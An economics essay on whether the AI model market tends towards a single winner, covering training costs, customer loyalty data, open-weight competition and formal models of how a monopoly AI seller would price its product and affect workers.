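An economy can therefore grow with few human customers, as long as somebody keeps investing and resources last. Whether its output is any use to people is a separate matter. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, puts people and machines on the same footing. Both supply work, and both use up part of output to maintain and multiply themselves. Together their shares make up the total:

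human use + machine use = output.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how output could grow while people are left with less. Suppose output rises from 100 to 300 while the resources that AI agents use up rise from 10 to 250. People then have 50 left instead of 90. If the agents used only 100, people would have 200, and the paper accepts that a stable economy like this is possible. It is less convincing when it lists activities that would inflate GDP in the bad case, such as high-frequency trading and automated lawsuits. Much of that would be intermediate demand, which GDP leaves out, so it would inflate GDP only where statisticians counted the agents' spending as investment or final consumption.

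People's share of output could become small without making them poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. An economy that grows by 19 percent a year is about 110 times as large after 27 years, so people would consume more than before even if their share of output fell from 80 percent to 1 percent. Absolute disempowerment could occur if machines outbid people for land and energy, and Barnett thinks wages could fall below subsistence in the same way.

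The argument for expecting the worse outcome is that people could lose what now makes the economy serve them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy serves people mainly because they have money to spend, and that they have money mainly because they can do useful work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly argues that if machines could sustain and expand an economy alone, people would have nothing to bargain with for good treatment, and companies would need a reason to look after them that didn't depend on what people produced.

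Competition could make this worse. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models firms that use AI to help produce more AI. Machines that steer production towards making more machines can displace machines that serve efficient production, just as organisms that reproduce faster displace others. According to the abstract posted on Marginal Revolution, the only stable competitive outcome pushes consumption down to "catastrophic levels" unless the AI is perfectly transparent.

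The counterargument is that people start out owning everything. A shareholder who gets no benefit from a company can demand a dividend or replace its managers, human or otherwise, and a few million rich people would be enough to keep the economy producing things that some humans want. This is a good reason to doubt that an economy would lose all its human customers while property law still worked. But ownership doesn't protect people who have no shares, and it is a weaker protection for owners who leave every decision to AI, because they may not be able to tell a company that is investing for their benefit from one that is merely expanding. A missing dividend would not reveal the problem for years, since fast-growing companies often pay none.

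*Beyond AI Taking Jobs* suggests watching for high unemployment alongside strong growth, a falling share of household consumption in GDP, and profits that come increasingly from sales between businesses. The consumption share can be misleading. It is about 70 percent in the United States, and a boom in data centres could lower it even if every household bought more than before. A fall in the amount that ordinary households consume while output keeps rising would be more worrying.

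## Does the AI market tend towards a single winner?

If owners, governments and firms keep buying once wages are gone, the first builder's profits will depend on how many rivals it has. OpenAI's early lead did not last long. According to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model in September 2023, and OpenAI had most of the market. A little over a year later, 16 laboratories had built models better than the original GPT-4, and several were free to download.

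By then the best models were close substitutes. Korinek and Vipra compare them on a leaderboard where people judge which of two models gave the better answer to a request. A formula turns the gap Δ between two models' scores into the chance that the higher-ranked one wins:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

OpenAI's best model scored 1340 and Google's 1303, so OpenAI's would beat Google's about 55 percent of the time. It would beat the fourth-placed model, from Anthropic, about 58 percent of the time. The leaders were still close in late 2026. Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index when it came out on 9 November, and eight days later Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

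Korinek and Vipra nevertheless think the market may become more concentrated, mainly because of what it costs to train a model.

### Training costs and natural monopoly

Because training is a fixed cost, the company with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer:

average cost = training cost ÷ units sold + running cost per unit.

Suppose training a model costs $10 billion, the model lasts a year, each unit of work costs $1 to run, and customers want 5 billion units that year. One company could serve them all at an average cost of $3 a unit. If two companies each trained a model and served half the market, their average cost would be $5. Economists use the term "natural monopoly" for a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. A town's water supply is the usual example.

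Two sellers of identical models would also struggle to both stay in business. Each could take the other's customers by charging slightly less, until the price fell to the $1 running cost and neither earned back any of its $10 billion. This is Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market was close to it because the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Such a price war is weak evidence against a future monopoly, since it can end when all but one company run out of money.

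A larger market has room for more sellers. If customers wanted 50 billion units, the average cost would be $1.20 for one company and $1.40 for each of two, and many customers would pay the difference to have a choice. The gap stays wide only if training budgets grow as fast as the market. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article in a Chinese business daily, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that spending on model development was running at $102.5 billion a year in 2026. Businesses were spending $176.8 billion a year on using AI, up from $1.7 billion in 2023. Even after this hundredfold growth, development still costs 58 cents for every dollar that businesses spend on using AI.

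Each training run may use less of that money than outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. He reported that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability. A rival that can learn or rediscover those algorithms can therefore catch up more easily. But the experiments that lead to better algorithms are also a fixed cost, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

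New companies have entered the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model in the top three. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can compete at the frontier. Few can spend that much, though, so training costs are more likely to lead to a handful of companies than to a single winner.

### Why a lead may not pay for itself

A leader can profit without keeping the market to itself for ever, as long as it stays ahead long enough to recover what it spent. Suppose its model costs $10 billion to build and is worth $2 more per unit of work than the nearest rival's. Both cost the same to run, and the rival sells at cost. The leader can then charge up to $2 above cost before its customers leave, and it sells 5 billion units a year. If the rival catches up after six months, the premium disappears, and the leader has earned

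$2 × 5 billion × ½ = $5 billion,

which is half of what the model cost. It would have needed a full year's lead to break even. A lead of eight days, like Fable 5.2's on the Epoch index, would have earned about $220 million, although a tie on an index doesn't mean that customers stop caring which model they use.

In a market ten times as large, the same six months would bring in $50 billion, and the leader would make a large profit. But that much revenue would attract more competitors. If five companies each spent $10 billion for an equal chance of winning it, the winner would make $40 billion and the other four would lose $10 billion each, so investors with equal stakes in all five would gain nothing. One company would make all the profits from that generation of models, but a different company might win the next time.

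The calculation changes if being ahead helps the leader build the next model sooner, as it might if AI did most of the research. It also changes if customers stay with the leader after the rival has caught up.

### Chips and talent

A company that controlled most of the world's AI chips could stop its rivals from training or running good models. Ownership is already concentrated. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that three companies control two thirds of AI compute.

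The company with the best model may still have to rent its chips from someone else. In its updated IPO filing, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $121.3 billion of its commitments are to Google's cloud business, and Google is one of its main competitors. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. According to Sacra, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter.

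When chips are scarce, part of the leader's return goes to whoever owns the chips. But scarcity also favours companies that can commit hundreds of billions of dollars years in advance, so it keeps small companies out more effectively than it protects the leader from Google.

Top researchers are scarce too, but they have tended to spread the technology between companies because, unlike chips, they can leave and take much of what they know with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI, so two of the four leading laboratories in 2024 had founders who came from another of the four.

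### Learning from users

*Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a survey paper by the economist Joshua Gans, opens with a summary that he had Claude write. The summary describes three connected markets, for training data, input data and AI predictions. In a hospital group, for example, old scans are training data for a diagnostic system, a new patient's scan is input data, and the diagnosis is the prediction. A newcomer could be shut out of any of the three markets, for example if the group kept its scans to itself or had already built another company's system into its software.

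A system in use also produces fresh data, which its developer can use to improve it. This can help a newcomer catch up, but only once it has users, which established companies already have. If improvements attract more users, who then produce more data, a small lead may grow until one company has nearly the whole market. Economists call this market tipping, one of the two main dangers to competition that Korinek and Vipra examine.

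Whether a market tips depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose two companies start with 55 and 45 percent of customers, and everyone chooses again each year. If the ratio of the new shares is the square of the ratio of the old ones, the leader's share rises from 55 percent to 60, 69, 83 and then 96 percent. If it is the square root, the leader's share falls to 52.5 and then 51 percent, approaching an even split. Customers prefer the bigger company in both cases, but the market tips only if that preference gives the company a larger lead than it already had.

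OpenAI's history suggests that the feedback loop between users and model quality has been fairly weak so far. OpenAI had the most users from the start, and far more paying consumers than Anthropic. AI companies generally do not train on business customers' data, so consumers should have been the more useful source of training data. Yet Anthropic and Google caught up with OpenAI's models. The loop may be stronger in specialised fields such as medicine, where competitors can't find the same data on the internet.

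### Do consumers stay?

The most detailed evidence on customer loyalty comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which uses credit and debit card records covering 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. The records come from the payments company Fiserv, which also pays one of the paper's four economists as a consultant (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). To make it more likely that they were seeing each person's main card, the economists counted only months with at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million consumers.

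In April 2026, 2.9 percent of consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI; 2.4 percent paid OpenAI and 0.5 percent paid Anthropic. Nearly all who paid had basic plans at $30 a month or less. People with incomes above $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those with incomes below $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people.

Individual AI providers kept only 20 to 45 percent of their paying customers after a year. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) compares this with business software, where the median company kept 91 percent of its existing revenue over a year, though that figure measures revenue rather than customers. Low retention also doesn't prove that people went to a rival, since some will have gone back to a free version. Switching between providers rose when one of them released a major new model,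 which is better evidence of competition. Many people paid for more than one service, but this became less common as each service became able to do more.

Egan and colleagues then estimated a model of consumer demand. Someone who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude might simply like AI a lot, or might find that each makes the other more useful. In the first case the products are rivals, so a price cut by one takes customers from the other, whereas in the second it brings the other more customers. By following the same people over time, the economists could separate a consumer's general taste for AI from a taste for one provider, and both from any benefit of having two services together.

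Egan and colleagues found that consumers are very sensitive to price and care much more about having AI than about which company provides it. They also found that people increasingly treat AI services as substitutes. They expect this to limit what any provider can charge and to leave consumers with a large share of the value, unless one provider builds a much better model than the others.

The market for paid subscriptions is nevertheless highly concentrated. By these figures, about 83 percent of paying consumers paid OpenAI. If the model is right, a company can have that large a share and still be unable to raise its price much, because its customers could easily switch. But consumers would pay for quality that rivals couldn't match, which a lasting lead in superhuman general intelligence would provide. The study gives good reason to doubt that brand or habit would protect a leader if rivals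 caught up, but it doesn't show whether they would catch up.

A study of app-store data, described by the University of Maryland's Smith School, found less rivalry. Between May 2023 and December 2025, big launches by seven AI assistants tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that the leading assistants took users from each other. The difference may arise because people can download several free apps but hesitate to pay for several subscriptions. A growing market also lets every company gain users at once, which becomes harder when growth slows.

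Consumers already get far more value from AI than they pay for. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) used choice experiments to estimate how much Americans would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 and the median $11.40. With 115 million adult users, the average implies a value of about $172 billion a year. If 2.9 percent of roughly 270 million American adults paid $30 a month, they would spend about $3 billion a year, or less than 2 percent of that value. This comparison probably overstates how much revenue sellers are missing, because people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The low median also suggests that most users would not pay much.

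### Business customers

Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026 but only about 20 percent of Anthropic's. Their study therefore leaves out most of Anthropic's business. The fullest figures on business customers are in Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), which draws on a September survey of about 400 American decision-makers. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures are worth comparing with others.

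| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | – |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | about $14 billion | – |
| Share of business spending on direct model access, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| The same share in 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Companies naming it their main platform for AI agents | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| American consumers who pay for it, April 2026 | 0.5% | 2.4% | – |

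By Menlo's estimate, the market for direct access to models is becoming more concentrated. The sum of the squared market shares, a common measure of concentration, rises from about 2,800 in 2025 to about 4,100 in 2026 for these three companies. American antitrust agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Together the three also received 69 percent of all business spending on AI, up from 50 percent a year earlier. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that in programming, the largest use, two companies share 70 percent of a $34 billion market, and one of them is well ahead.

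The row on agent platforms comes from an August survey by VentureBeat, in which Anthropic ranked third. Only 38 percent of companies using Anthropic's platform made it their main one (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Both surveys could be right, because Menlo measures spending rather than the number of companies, which is what VentureBeat measures. Anthropic depends heavily on large customers. About 11,900 of them provided 74 percent of its revenue over the year to September, an average of $2.2 million each, while some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Spending on direct access also leaves out much of what Google sells to businesses, because Google includes AI in its office software and cloud services (Pejic, 2026, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*).

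The leader's profits depend heavily on how loyal these business customers will be. In the earlier example, the leader spent $10 billion on its model and earned back $5 billion before its rival caught up. Suppose its customers would now rather pay 40 cents more per unit than switch. This premium brings in $2 billion in the first year. If a fixed fraction r of the customers stays each year, the premium brings in a total of $2 billion ÷ (1 − r), ignoring interest.

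| Customers who stay each year | Earned after the lead ends | Profit after the $10 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (lowest AI provider) | $2.5 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| 45% (highest AI provider) | $3.6 billion | −$1.4 billion |
| 91% (business software) | $22.2 billion | $17.2 billion |

The leader still loses money if its customers stay at the rates consumers do, but if they stay at rates like those for business software, it makes far more after its lead has ended than during it. It is not yet clear which rates are closer to those of businesses buying AI. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that its customers of a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. That figure mostly reflects rapid growth, and many customers could have left even so. Nordqvist notes that businesses also have to think about security and staff training before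 they change suppliers. But a very capable AI agent could do much of the work of moving a company from one supplier to another, so the leader's own product could make it easier for customers to leave.

None of this has produced much profit yet. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, but *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth had slowed and the company had returned to an operating loss. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, about 8 percent of revenue, and lost $567 million in the third. The loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which Anthropic would again have made an operating profit of about 8 percent of revenue. OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times as large as Anthropic's, according to Pejic, although the two companies' accounts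 are not fully comparable.

Investors are betting that this will change. Anthropic's flotation in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion and, together with a private placement, raised $107 billion. At 25 times yearly profit, that valuation would require $60 billion in annual profit. Pejic argues that capital is now a barrier, because money buys better models and OpenAI would find it hard to go public at the price it wants. He expects a race between Anthropic and Google. The $107 billion is only an eighth of what Anthropic has committed to spend, so its customers will have to pay for most of the rest.

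Their spending may also grow more slowly. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that AI spending by customers of Ramp, a business payments company, rose 1.65 percent in October. Over a year, that rate would compound to about 22 percent, far below the 47 percent growth in Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone. If the whole market slowed this much, a company could keep up its earlier growth only by taking customers from its rivals.

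### Owning the neighbouring stages

The other danger that Korinek and Vipra examine is vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of production. Google is the clearest case. It designs its own chips, runs a cloud business, trains models and reaches customers through its search engine and phones. It can therefore train and run models without paying another company's profit margin on computing, and it can offer its AI to people who already use its other products. In early 2026 it began connecting its Gemini assistant to users' email, photos and search history. Lisa suggests that this kind of integration may keep subscribers from leaving, since they would lose it if they switched to another assistant.

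According to the summary of Gans's paper, companies with established platforms can similarly hold off a better AI by building a worse one into products that people already use. Google's share of direct spending fell from 21 to 9 percent, which suggests that owning every stage doesn't guarantee success with customers who can choose a model separately. The advantage is probably larger with customers who get AI as part of their office software.

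Cloud companies can also profit without having the best model. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud companies are best placed to win the AI race because every developer that tries to build larger models has to buy more computing power from them. This is also a form of concentration, but the returns go to the developers' suppliers.

The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) looks at the wider economy and separates companies that use AI from those that develop it. Companies that adopted older kinds of AI did not gain significantly more market power. For generative AI, the evidence points to opportunities for small firms as well as advantages for firms that were already strong. Among developers, sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated. Companies with AI patents also raised their markups (the gap between price and cost) faster,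 especially in information technology, where AI is something they sell. These are correlations, and successful companies may file more patents. The paper also found that large established companies often buy AI start-ups, which removes possible rivals before they grow.

People worry most about the precedent of the internet, an open network that ended up with a few dominant companies. *Contested Ground*, by the economic consultancy CRA, finds that the economics of generative AI differ in important ways from those of search and social media. Social networks are valuable mainly because other people use them, but an AI model that reviews contracts would be just as useful to a law firm if no other firm had it, and possibly more so.

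### Cheap models behind the leaders

A leader also has to compete with open-weight models, which any company with the hardware can run. The best of them, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the best closed models. In September 2026 American businesses paid an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones, according to Menlo's figures in 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). The average price of open models had fallen by 70 percent in a year, and businesses' use of them had grown 22.5-fold, compared with 12.1-fold for closed models.

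Open models therefore rose from 11 to 19 percent of the tokens that American businesses used, but their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent because of their low prices. Chinese models accounted for 89 percent of the spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone accounted for 61 percent. Most businesses evidently think a better model is worth about five times the price, at least for some of their work. A mistake in an important program can cost far more than the tokens needed to write it.

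This is good evidence that buyers still pay a premium for quality, and it partly contradicts Egan and colleagues' consumer data, which suggest that the products are interchangeable. But buyers pay the premium only for work where a few months of progress matter. Korinek and Vipra calculate that OpenAI cut the price of the same amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months after releasing GPT-4, while also improving the model. Once an open model can do a job well enough, the price of that job falls to little more than the cost of running the model, and the leader can charge a premium only for harder work.

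Superhuman general intelligence could make it difficult to charge more for the best model in ordinary work. Once a payroll system gets every payslip right, a company would gain nothing from a smarter one. But a trading firm, a drug company or an army competes directly with rivals and might pay a great deal for a slightly better model, since a customer with the second-best might lose every trade, patent or battle. The leader's premium could therefore last longest where its customers are trying to beat one another. 岳 reports that Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, thinks the strongest models are getting most of the money but that no company's lead is permanent.

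### Four possible markets, and a crash

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts the possible outcomes by how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| | Little capital needed | Much capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Models are interchangeable | "Generic AI": profits move to applications and distribution | "Brent Crude AI": profits go to owners of infrastructure |
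| Models differ | "Specialized Frontiers": companies with special data lead in their own fields | "Big AI": a few large companies share high profits |

The market of late 2026 lies between Gahntz's "Brent Crude AI" and "Big AI" scenarios. Building a top model takes enormous capital, and the best two are about equal, but businesses still pay much more for them than for open models. Gahntz argues that only "Big AI" would justify the valuations of the leading laboratories. Even there he expects a few large sellers, so none of his four scenarios has a single winner among the laboratories. He also concludes that suppliers of chips and computing win in all four. That seems right as long as demand keeps growing, but a company that has built too many data centres can lose a lot of money.

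*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that such losses could make the industry more concentrated, because dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a crash like those of the railroads, unless regulators act first. American railroad building went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and spending on it reached nearly 5 percent of GDP in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026). A crash would favour companies that still had cash. If a bankrupt laboratory had to sell a $10 billion data centre for $3 billion, the buyer would have much lower costs than anyone who later built one at full price.

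A crash could come even if the technology worked well. In *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, DeLong (2025) reposts an argument by the economics writer Noah Smith, who compares AI to airlines. Airlines are extremely useful and technically advanced, but they make almost no profit because competition passes the benefits on to passengers. AI companies could likewise spend hundreds of billions of dollars on models that everyone uses and still fail to repay their investors. Some would then go out of business and the survivors could raise their prices, so fierce competition now would lead to concentration later, as in the natural monopoly example.

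The railroad comparison may understate the danger. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's CITP, argues that the owners of AI infrastructure, unlike earlier infrastructure owners, may be able to take a share of their customers' productivity gains, including after a crash. It also names open-weight models as a possible counterweight. A bankrupt company can't take back a model it has published, so anyone who can rent chips could keep running it. Newcomers would have a good model to start from, and they might also get cheap computing if the surviving cloud companies had idle chips and still competed to rent them out.

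## What could a sole seller charge, and who would pay?

A few large sellers look more likely than a single winner, but a crash or a long lead could still leave one company with the only AI of its quality. Human pay would cap what that company could charge, and below that cap its most profitable price would depend on how many customers it would lose by charging more.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculate this price for an AI that copies one human skill. They use Lerner's rule, a standard formula for a monopolist's most profitable price:

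(price − running cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity of demand.

People who still do the job compete with the AI, so the seller must charge less while many of them remain. Suppose the job pays $100 and the AI costs $50 to run. If the elasticity of demand for the work is 3, as Lehr and Restrepo assume, the seller first charges about $66. Anyone still in the job also earns $66, because employers can't tell the AI's work from a person's. As workers move to other jobs over the years, the price rises to $75. If the AI costs $20 to run, it does nearly all the work from the start, and the seller charges about $30.

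These markups are modest because an elasticity of 3 is high. Demirer and colleagues measured an elasticity of 1.11 on OpenRouter. With that figure, the rule would give a price about ten times the running cost once the workers had gone. The price would then stay near their old pay only because people could come back to the job.

### A usage fee and an access fee

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, include this threat of going back to human workers in their model of a country that imports its AI from a foreign monopolist. The country has two sectors, neither of which trades abroad. In the first, for example restaurants and care homes, skilled and unskilled people do all the work. In the second, many firms sell slightly different versions of a product, and each can replace either all of its unskilled workers with AI or none. The displaced workers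 must find jobs in the first sector, where each extra worker adds less output than the last, so their wages fall.

The seller can charge firms a usage fee and an access fee. The usage fee is a price per unit of work, like today's token prices, and firms pass it on to their customers with their usual markup. The access fee is a fixed sum that a firm pays to use the AI. It doesn't change a firm's cost per unit, but fewer firms can earn enough to cover it, so customers have less choice.

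Suppose the second sector handles insurance claims. Each claim takes $20 of a skilled assessor's time and $80 of clerks' time, and AI can replace only the clerks. Customers spend $300 million a year on claims handling. The elasticity of demand between firms, σ, is 3, so each firm charges 1.5 times its unit cost, or $150 a claim. Each firm also buys a $100,000 licence from the government, which shares the money among households. New firms enter until their margins just cover the licence, at which point there are 1,000 firms.

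A firm in this position would pay up to $80 per claim for AI if it were the only one to adopt it. But when every firm adopts, the clerks crowd into the first sector and their wages fall by, say, a quarter. Any firm could now drop the AI and hire clerks again for $60 per claim, so the seller can't charge more than $60. An access fee lowers this limit further, because a firm that goes back to clerks avoids it. The limit is

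highest usage fee = C × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − S,

where C is the cost of a claim with clerks at their new wage ($80), F is the licence fee, φ is the access fee and S is the assessor's time ($20). Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier. The table applies their formulas, with wages and total spending on claims held constant and an AI that costs its seller nothing to run.

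| | Usage fee | Access fee | Price of a claim | Firms | Seller's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | – | $150 | 1,000 | – |
| Usage fee only | $60 | – | $120 | 1,000 | $150 million |
| Most profitable pair of fees | $30 | $152,000 | $76 | 397 | $181 million |
| Usage fee capped at $20 | $20 | $300,000 | $60 | 250 | $175 million |
| Usage fee capped at $20, access fee banned | $20 | – | $60 | 1,000 | $100 million |

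A cap on the usage fee alone would cost the seller only $6 million, because the seller would double the access fee and recover most of the money. A ban on access fees alone would raise the usage fee from $30 to $60. Only a limit on both fees would take much profit from the seller and give customers low prices and a full choice of firms.

The seller would be wrong to keep the usage fee low and take its profit through the access fee, because an access fee drives customers out of business. That pricing would suit a textbook monopoly with a fixed number of customers. With no usage fee, the seller could charge each firm $1.5 million for access, but only about 60 firms would be left and it would earn $94 million.

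The three rows in which the seller charges as much as it can are equally good for customers. The model's price index counts a loss of variety as a price rise, and along the frontier lower prices exactly offset the smaller choice. Customers are still better off than before AI, but only by as much as the fall in clerks' wages would have saved them without any AI, and the seller takes the rest of the benefit.

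A training programme that found the clerks better jobs would therefore also help the seller. If their time cost $75 per claim instead of $60, the seller could charge a usage fee of up to $75. This is a good reason to combine such programmes with limits on both fees, as Athey and Scott Morton recommend. They also warn that a country may lose the skills and organisation it needs to work without AI. Firms could then no longer threaten to go back to clerks, and the seller could charge more.

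### Can a country lose by buying AI?

Each firm adopts AI because it saves money, without considering that its clerks will push down other people's wages or that its fees will go abroad. The country as a whole can therefore end up poorer. Athey and Scott Morton compare real income with and without AI as the product of three ratios:

(old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (new income ÷ old income)^(1 + α/(σ − 1)),

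where α is the share of income that households spend on the second sector. The three terms measure cheaper production, lost variety and the change in national income.

If α is a fifth in the claims example, national income is $1.5 billion. With the most profitable pair of fees, the first two terms add up to a gain of about 4.6 percent, which a 4 percent fall in national income would cancel. The fall in licence payments, from $100 million to about $40 million, is already about 4 percent of national income, before counting the clerks' lower pay.

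Lower income also reduces spending on claims, so the seller's fees shrink its own market. In the model, the seller can therefore choose to stop short of the frontier, especially if the first sector needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions. This is a mild form of the problem in the small economy at the beginning, where a company that collected everyone's wages left its customers unable to pay.

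### Double harm

In standard models, workers who lose their jobs to a machine benefit if the machine becomes more expensive, because firms hire some of them back. Athey and Scott Morton show that workers can instead lose twice, first when cheap AI arrives and again when its price goes up, which they call double harm.

Suppose sellers of the AI in the claims example first charge a usage fee of $20 and no access fee, perhaps because several of them are competing. Clerks' wages fall by 25 percent. The price of a claim drops from $150 to $60, which lowers the cost of living by 17 percent if households spend a fifth of their income on claims and other prices don't change. Clerks' real wages are then 10 percent lower than before AI. Now suppose one seller takes over the market and raises the usage fee to $60. Clerks don't get their old jobs back, because AI is still no more expensive than they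 are. But a claim now costs $120, and clerks' real wages are 22 percent lower than before AI. They would need a 15 percent raise to make up for the higher price of claims.

The arrival of superhuman general intelligence doesn't always hurt the clerks. If the usage fee were near zero, a claim would cost $30 and the clerks would be about 3 percent better off despite the wage cut. The first loss occurs only if wages fall by more than the cost of living, which is more likely if other sectors can't make good use of displaced workers.

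The second loss occurs only if the higher fee doesn't bring jobs back, which the all-or-nothing choice ensures as long as the fee stays below the frontier. Households must also spend enough on goods made with AI for their prices to matter. Finally, the loss depends on the first sector, because a higher fee shrinks the second sector and some of its skilled workers move to the first. If they can do the same work as unskilled people, both groups' real wages fall. If the two groups need each other, as surgeons need porters, the arrival of skilled workers raises demand for unskilled workers and may leave the unskilled better off.

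Double harm is harder to produce when both sectors sell at world prices. A higher AI price then hurts unskilled workers only if the sector using AI relies on them more than the other sector does. For both losses to occur, that sector must switch from relying mainly on unskilled workers to relying more on skilled ones as AI gets cheaper, then switch back when AI is cheap enough to replace skilled workers too.

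Catherine Tucker, an MIT economist, was the discussant for "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare" and published a *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025). Describing her conference comment on the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Monetizing AI* (2025), she called the fear a "double whammy", in which workers lose their jobs and a monopolist then takes the gains they should have had as consumers. She objected that this depends on how AI companies make money, and she thought the fear assumed a monthly subscription whose price could rise without limit. In the late 1990s, people worried that Microsoft would charge companies like Disney large sums for a place in its browser's menu of "channels". The channels soon disappeared, and advertising paid for much of the internet instead.

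Tucker is right that economists have been poor at predicting how new technologies will make money. But Athey and Scott Morton model sales to businesses, which already provide most of Anthropic's revenue, so their result doesn't depend on consumer subscriptions. Tucker accepts that with business sales, what matters is how competitive the sellers and their customers are, and in 2025 she saw little sign of barriers to new AI companies. Advertising would also be a weak alternative if wages disappeared, because advertisers pay to reach people with money to spend.

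### A monopolist that has to hire people

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about displaced workers. In their model, the AI producer is domestic and needs workers to build AI. To analyze taxes, they divide workers into those AI can replace and those, such as engineers, who build AI but could work elsewhere. They treat AI and replaceable workers as perfect substitutes, so while firms use both, the price of AI equals the replaceable workers' wage.

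A monopolist in this model knows that selling more AI will lower that wage, and with it the price of AI, and that hiring more builders will raise their pay. It therefore produces less than competing companies would, and the shift from people to AI is slower.

The table gives results for a simple case of the model, with equal numbers of replaceable workers and builders. Only builders make AI, and each builder assigned to this makes enough AI to do the work of four replaceable workers.

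| | Before AI | Competing AI producers | One AI producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 125 | 119 |
| Replaceable workers' pay | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Builders' pay | 50 | 100 | 72 |
| AI producer's profit | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The monopoly reduces output by 6, but replaceable workers earn 10 more than they would under competition. A high price for AI protects them because each unit the monopolist withholds leaves work for a person. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a higher fee below the frontier does not leave work for people.

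The effect of a price control differs in the same way. If the government caps the price of AI at its competitive level, output rises to 125 but replaceable workers' pay falls to 25. These workers gain from the cap only if the government also compensates them. Transferring 25 to them from the builders would restore them to 50 and leave the builders with 75. Without the cap, bringing the workers to 50 would cost the builders only 15, but the builders would keep only 57 because they would earn less before the transfer.

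As in the layoff model, a tax on part of the profit raises money without changing what the company does. In the example, the replaceable workers lose 15, which is more than the company's entire profit of 12. A 50 percent tax on that profit raises 6, and builders who pay for the rest of the compensation keep 63. Just after firms begin to use AI, wages fall in proportion to the improvement in AI, while profit at first grows only with the square of that improvement. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, profit equals the loss once one builder can make AI equivalent to about 5.9 workers. Until then, a government that wanted to compensate everyone would have to tax the builders too.

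Jackson and Kanik treat a 100 percent tax as equivalent to a price cap because they assume that a company that keeps none of its profit would produce the competitive amount. But such a company doesn't care how much it produces, and if it left production unchanged, the builders would end up with 69 instead of 75. They also leave open whether the prospect of monopoly profit speeds up the development of AI, which matters a great deal if that prospect attracts the funding for training.

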